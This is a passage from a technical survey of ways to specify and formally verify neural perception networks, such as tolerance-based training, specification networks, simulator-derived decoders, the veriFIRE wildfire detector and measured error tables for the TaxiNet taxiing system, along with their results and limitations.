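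Some researchers still verify only part of a network because their solvers can't handle all of it. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses solvers that search over a limited number of two-valued variables, so it encloses the values at a chosen layer in a sound box and verifies only the layers after that one. This is the approach of Lemma 2, and it needs no monitor. It is practical because the inputs are small variations of a known image, which keeps the box small, whereas a box for every image a camera could record would be far too wide.

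Proving a property such as "never far left on a right-hand bend" would still require the cut, even with a faster tool. A proof that started from the pixels would lack a usable set of images, because the engineers recorded the region only at the cut layer.

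## Other ways to specify what a perception network must do

A solver cannot use a picture's meaning directly, so a proof about what the picture shows needs a substitute. Cheng and colleagues used a characterizer trained on people's judgements, together with a region around the features of recorded images. Other researchers have used labels, separate networks, simulators and tables of measured errors, and engineers have to trust something different with each substitute.

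### A tolerance around each label

A direct-perception network's training labels give the correct output for every recorded image. In his paper on robust direct perception, Cheng used these labels as the specification and built his tolerance Δ into the training instead of checking it afterwards.

Ordinary training penalises the squared distance between output and label, so it keeps correcting outputs that are already good enough. Cheng instead defines the error as 0 if the output is within Δ of the label, and otherwise as the amount by which the distance exceeds Δ. If the label is 300 pixels and Δ is 10, an output of 308 has no error and an output of 325 has an error of 15. The training loss is the average of the squared errors.

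To cover images that resemble the training images, Cheng also varied the features. For each training image, the training program takes the feature vector at a chosen layer, lets every value change by up to κ, and uses interval arithmetic to compute a range that contains all the resulting outputs. The error is now the average of the errors at the range's two ends. In one of the paper's cases, the output range is [−2, 5.5] and the tolerated interval is [−1, 4]. The range extends past the interval by 1 at the bottom and 1.5 at the top, so the error is (1 + 1.5) / 2 = 1.25.

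Cheng proves that if the training loss is exactly 0, any image whose features are all within κ of a training image's features gets an output within Δ of the training image's label. Because κ limits differences in features rather than pixels, the guarantee can cover changes that alter many pixels at once, such as a distortion of the whole picture.

Cheng notes that in practice the loss never approaches 0. His argument applies to each training image separately, so the guarantee still holds around every image whose error is 0, but he does not report how many such images there were. The argument also assumes that images with similar features have similar correct outputs. If a wet bend produces almost the same features as a straight road in the training set, then under the guarantee the network will wrongly treat the bend as straight.

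Cheng tried the method on networks that find the centre of the car's lane in public motorway images. He trained 20 networks that differed only in their random seeds, picked the best six, and trained these for ten more passes through the data with Δ = 10 pixels and κ = 0.01. Then he measured how strongly he had to perturb an image to move an originally perfect prediction by 80 pixels. The extra training meant that a large share of the images needed a stronger perturbation for some of the six networks, but it made little difference for others.

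The six networks became more robust with little change in average accuracy. But Cheng compared them with their earlier versions, not with networks given ten more passes of ordinary training, so some of the gain may have come from the extra training alone. The test also perturbed pixels, not the features that the guarantee covers.

Cheng planned to take the idea of a contractual tolerance to standards bodies to help revise ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when a driving function has no fault but isn't good enough for the situation. ISO has since published a separate document on AI safety in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024). Cheng suggested combining his method with testing and formal verification because his method gives no guarantee far from the training data.

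### Networks as specifications

In 2022, Xie and colleagues included a second neural network in the specification, as Cheng and colleagues had done in 2019. Xie's group described their approach as the first neuro-symbolic one in formal verification, meaning that it combines neural networks with logical formulas. They did not cite the 2019 paper. In their main example, one network drives a car and a specification network recognises stop signs. The property requires the driving network to output "decelerate" whenever the specification network detects a stop sign.

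Unlike a characterizer, the specification network receives the image itself. Xie and colleagues would prefer it to differ from the main network in both architecture and training data, and they suggest that regulators or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply reference networks. A separate network might recognise a wet bend that the main network's early layers have missed. However, separately trained networks can still make the same mistakes. For example, glare on a wet road may mislead both.

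This independence makes the proof much harder, because it has to start from the pixels and include both networks in full. Xie and colleagues therefore used very small networks and shrank pictures of traffic signs to 16 × 16 pixels. The main network had three hidden layers of 12 neurons, and the specification networks had three layers of five. The researchers tried to prove that whenever the specification network recognised a particular sign, the main network gave the image the same class.

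Xie and colleagues proved the property for all the traffic-sign networks, which they attributed to the low resolution. For handwritten digits, every attempt produced a counterexample except one that ran out of time. The traffic-sign result is surprising because the property had to hold for meaningless images too. It may have held because some of the tiny specification networks hardly ever detected their sign, which would make the property trivially true. Xie and colleagues did not report these networks' accuracy.

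They also used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, to exclude meaningless images. After training on digits, an autoencoder usually reconstructs digits well and other images badly, so they applied the property only to images with a small reconstruction error. The counterexamples to a property about the classifier's confidence had looked like random noise, but with this restriction they looked much more like digits. The classifiers still failed. The autoencoder serves the same purpose as the recorded region in the Audi proof, but it is part of the property, so the solver has to handle another network.

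Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, used the main network's own activation pattern instead of a second network. For the digit 1, they listed the neurons that were on for at least 99% of the training images and those that were off for at least 99%. They proved that the network classifies every input with this pattern as a 1, however far it is from any training image. The pattern covered 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%, whereas small regions around the training images covered none. But because the pattern comes from the network itself, it can't show whether the network has learned to recognize the digit correctly. If some 7s also produce the pattern, the proof guarantees that the network will misclassify them as 1s.

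### Simulators and image generators

A simulator avoids the problem of recognising a bend because it draws the image from settings that include the road's curvature. In *CAMUS*, Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) proposed including the simulator in the proof. If *g* is the simulator and *s* its settings, such as the weather and the positions of pedestrians, the solver has to show that the network's output on the image *g*(*s*) is right for every *s*. This defines a pedestrian as whatever the simulator draws when its settings include one.

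The solver needs the simulator as a formula, which is a serious problem when a realistic simulator has thousands or millions of settings. Girard-Satabin and colleagues described only a toy example, in which the obstacles were single white pixels and the network had to warn of any in the lower half of the image. They left the results to a later version of the paper.

In *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020) replaced the simulator with a small network, the decoder, trained to imitate it using 10,000 simulated images. The decoder takes a car's distance from a lane marking and its angle to the marking, and generates the corresponding view as a 16 × 16 image. A direct-perception network then uses this image to estimate the car's distance from the marking, and the solver checks whether the estimate is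 within 0.25 metres of the distance given to the decoder.

Serrano and colleagues divided the range of distances and angles into 400 cells. They proved the property in 218 of them (55%) and found counterexamples in 56, while the solver could not decide the remaining 126. The computation took 208 hours. Each counterexample consists of a distance and an angle, so engineers can tell at which car positions the property fails without interpreting an unusual image. When the images also included gaps in the lane marking, the team could prove only 37% of the cells correct, even with a tolerance of 0.5 metres.

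Later work applied the idea to larger networks. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* presents SEVIN, a method for checking nearly the same right-turn property as the Audi proof. The researchers recorded images and steering commands on a simulated track. They trained an encoder to compress each 80 × 64 image into eight numbers, its latent code, and a decoder to rebuild the image from the code. They grouped the codes by steering command and enclosed each group in a convex region. The solver checks that the controller steers right on every image the decoder produces from a code in the right-turn region.

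On clean images, two controllers, including the widely used network ResNet18, satisfied all five properties tested, two about the direction of steering and three about its amount. Each proof took less than a second, while verification from the pixels took roughly ten times as long. The researchers then retrained the encoder and decoder on images with altered brightness or added blur. ResNet18 passed every blur test, but when brightness varied between 50% and 150% of the original, it failed the right-turn property and one of the properties about the amount of steering. The other controller failed one property when brightness varied by only 20%.

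These results apply to images the decoder produces. To extend them to camera images, the researchers assume that the controller gives nearly the same output for an original image and its reconstruction, and they aimed for a difference of about 1%. They can measure this difference on recorded images but not on new ones. A decoder trained to minimise average error also tends to smooth out rare details, and the proof wouldn't cover glare on a wet road if the decoder left it out.

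The paper describes the labels as steering commands recorded while the simulator's autopilot was driving, but its formula for the right-turn group selects images on which the controller under test already steers right. If the researchers followed the formula, they left out the right-hand bends where the controller steers left, and the proof shows little more than that the controller behaves consistently between images it gets right. If they used the autopilot's commands instead, the property would be a real test of the controller. In either case, they used only codes within two standard deviations of the group's average, so the most unusual bends may fall outside the region, even though the researchers enlarged it slightly. SEVIN also has no runtime monitor to warn when the car meets one of these bends.

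### Adding a fire to a recorded image

If the condition is an object, engineers can add it to a real image instead of generating a whole one. *veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) did this for a system that the Israeli defence company Elbit Systems developed to detect wildfires from aircraft. The system's second-stage network, which has about 92,000 parameters, compares two successive infrared images of the same small area and scores how likely it is that a fire has appeared.

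The researchers took background images from real flights and added an artificial fire to the later image of each pair. The resulting image is *b* + *αt*, where *b* is the background, *t* is the pattern of the fire, and *α* sets the fire's intensity. They tried to prove that increasing *α* from 1 to any value up to 2 never lowers the score below its original value. Only *α* varies, and the solver settled each of the 2,011 cases within five minutes. The property held in 1,134 cases (56%) and failed in 877. Some of these failures may be harmless, since a lower score can still be high enough to raise an alarm.

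A second property requires the network to raise that alarm for every position of a distant fire within a pixel, every plausible amount of blur and every intensity in the operating range. Such a fire looks like a single point, which the sensor's optics blur over neighbouring pixels by an amount that differs slightly between sensors. The manufacturer's formula for the blur was too complicated for the solver, so Refaeli and colleagues trained a small network to imitate it.

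| Property | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger fire never lowers the score | 1,134 | 877 | 0 |
| The alarm is raised for every position, blur and intensity | 548 | 212 | 1,251 |

When four numbers could vary instead of one, the solver exceeded its four-hour limit per case in 62% of the cases. The proofs also depend on the network that imitates the blur. Its errors on held-out data were smaller than the sensor's noise, but the researchers have not yet verified it for all inputs.

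Each proof covers many possible fires but only one recorded background, so it does not extend to terrain the aircraft has never photographed. The method would not work for a bend in the road, because a bend changes the whole scene. It might work for traffic in adjacent lanes, the condition on which the characterizer in the Audi study failed, since engineers could add a lorry to recorded motorway images. However, a nearby lorry can vary in many more ways than a point-sized fire.

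### Measured errors in place of a proof about images

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) measured how often the perception network was wrong and calculated how its errors would affect the vehicle. They did not try to prove anything about the network itself. Their main example is TaxiNet, a direct-perception network from Boeing that estimates an aircraft's heading and its distance from the taxiway centreline.

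A person can sort recorded images into bright and dark ones without defining either condition mathematically. For each condition, Watson and colleagues made a table of how often TaxiNet produced each estimate when the aircraft was in a given position. They combined the table with models of the controller and the aircraft's movement to calculate the probability that the aircraft would stray too far from the centreline. The size of the network doesn't matter, because the calculation uses the table in place of the network.

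TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. The next table gives the highest probability of failure over two periods of 20 time steps each, assuming the aircraft has at least a 90% chance of starting in the stated position.

| Lighting | Starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead | Starts at the far right |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | 21.5% |
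| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 45.2% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 45.5% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% | 61.3% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% | 39.9% |

With a single table for all images, the failure rate from the centreline is about 31%, which is ten times the rate in bright light and little more than half the rate in the dark. For a simulated race car with a laser scanner, the method gave a highest probability of failure of 34% on four left turns in a row and only 7% on four right turns, so the car's designers would know to work on left turns.

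Engineers often can't predict the order in which conditions will occur, and Watson and colleagues derived a bound on the probability of failure that holds for any order. Suppose that from a given set of starting states, the probability of failure in any one period is at most ε, and that a vehicle that doesn't fail always ends the period in the same set. The probability of failure over *k* periods is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. If ε is 1%, the bound for 20 periods is about 18%.

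These probabilities are reliable only if the recorded images represent the conditions in which the network will be used. If the dark images all come from dry nights, the table may greatly understate the network's errors in rain. The calculation also draws an error from the table at each time step independently of the previous error. But a shadow that misleads the network in one frame will probably mislead it in the next, and consecutive errors in the same direction can carry an aircraft much further off the centreline than the same number of scattered errors.
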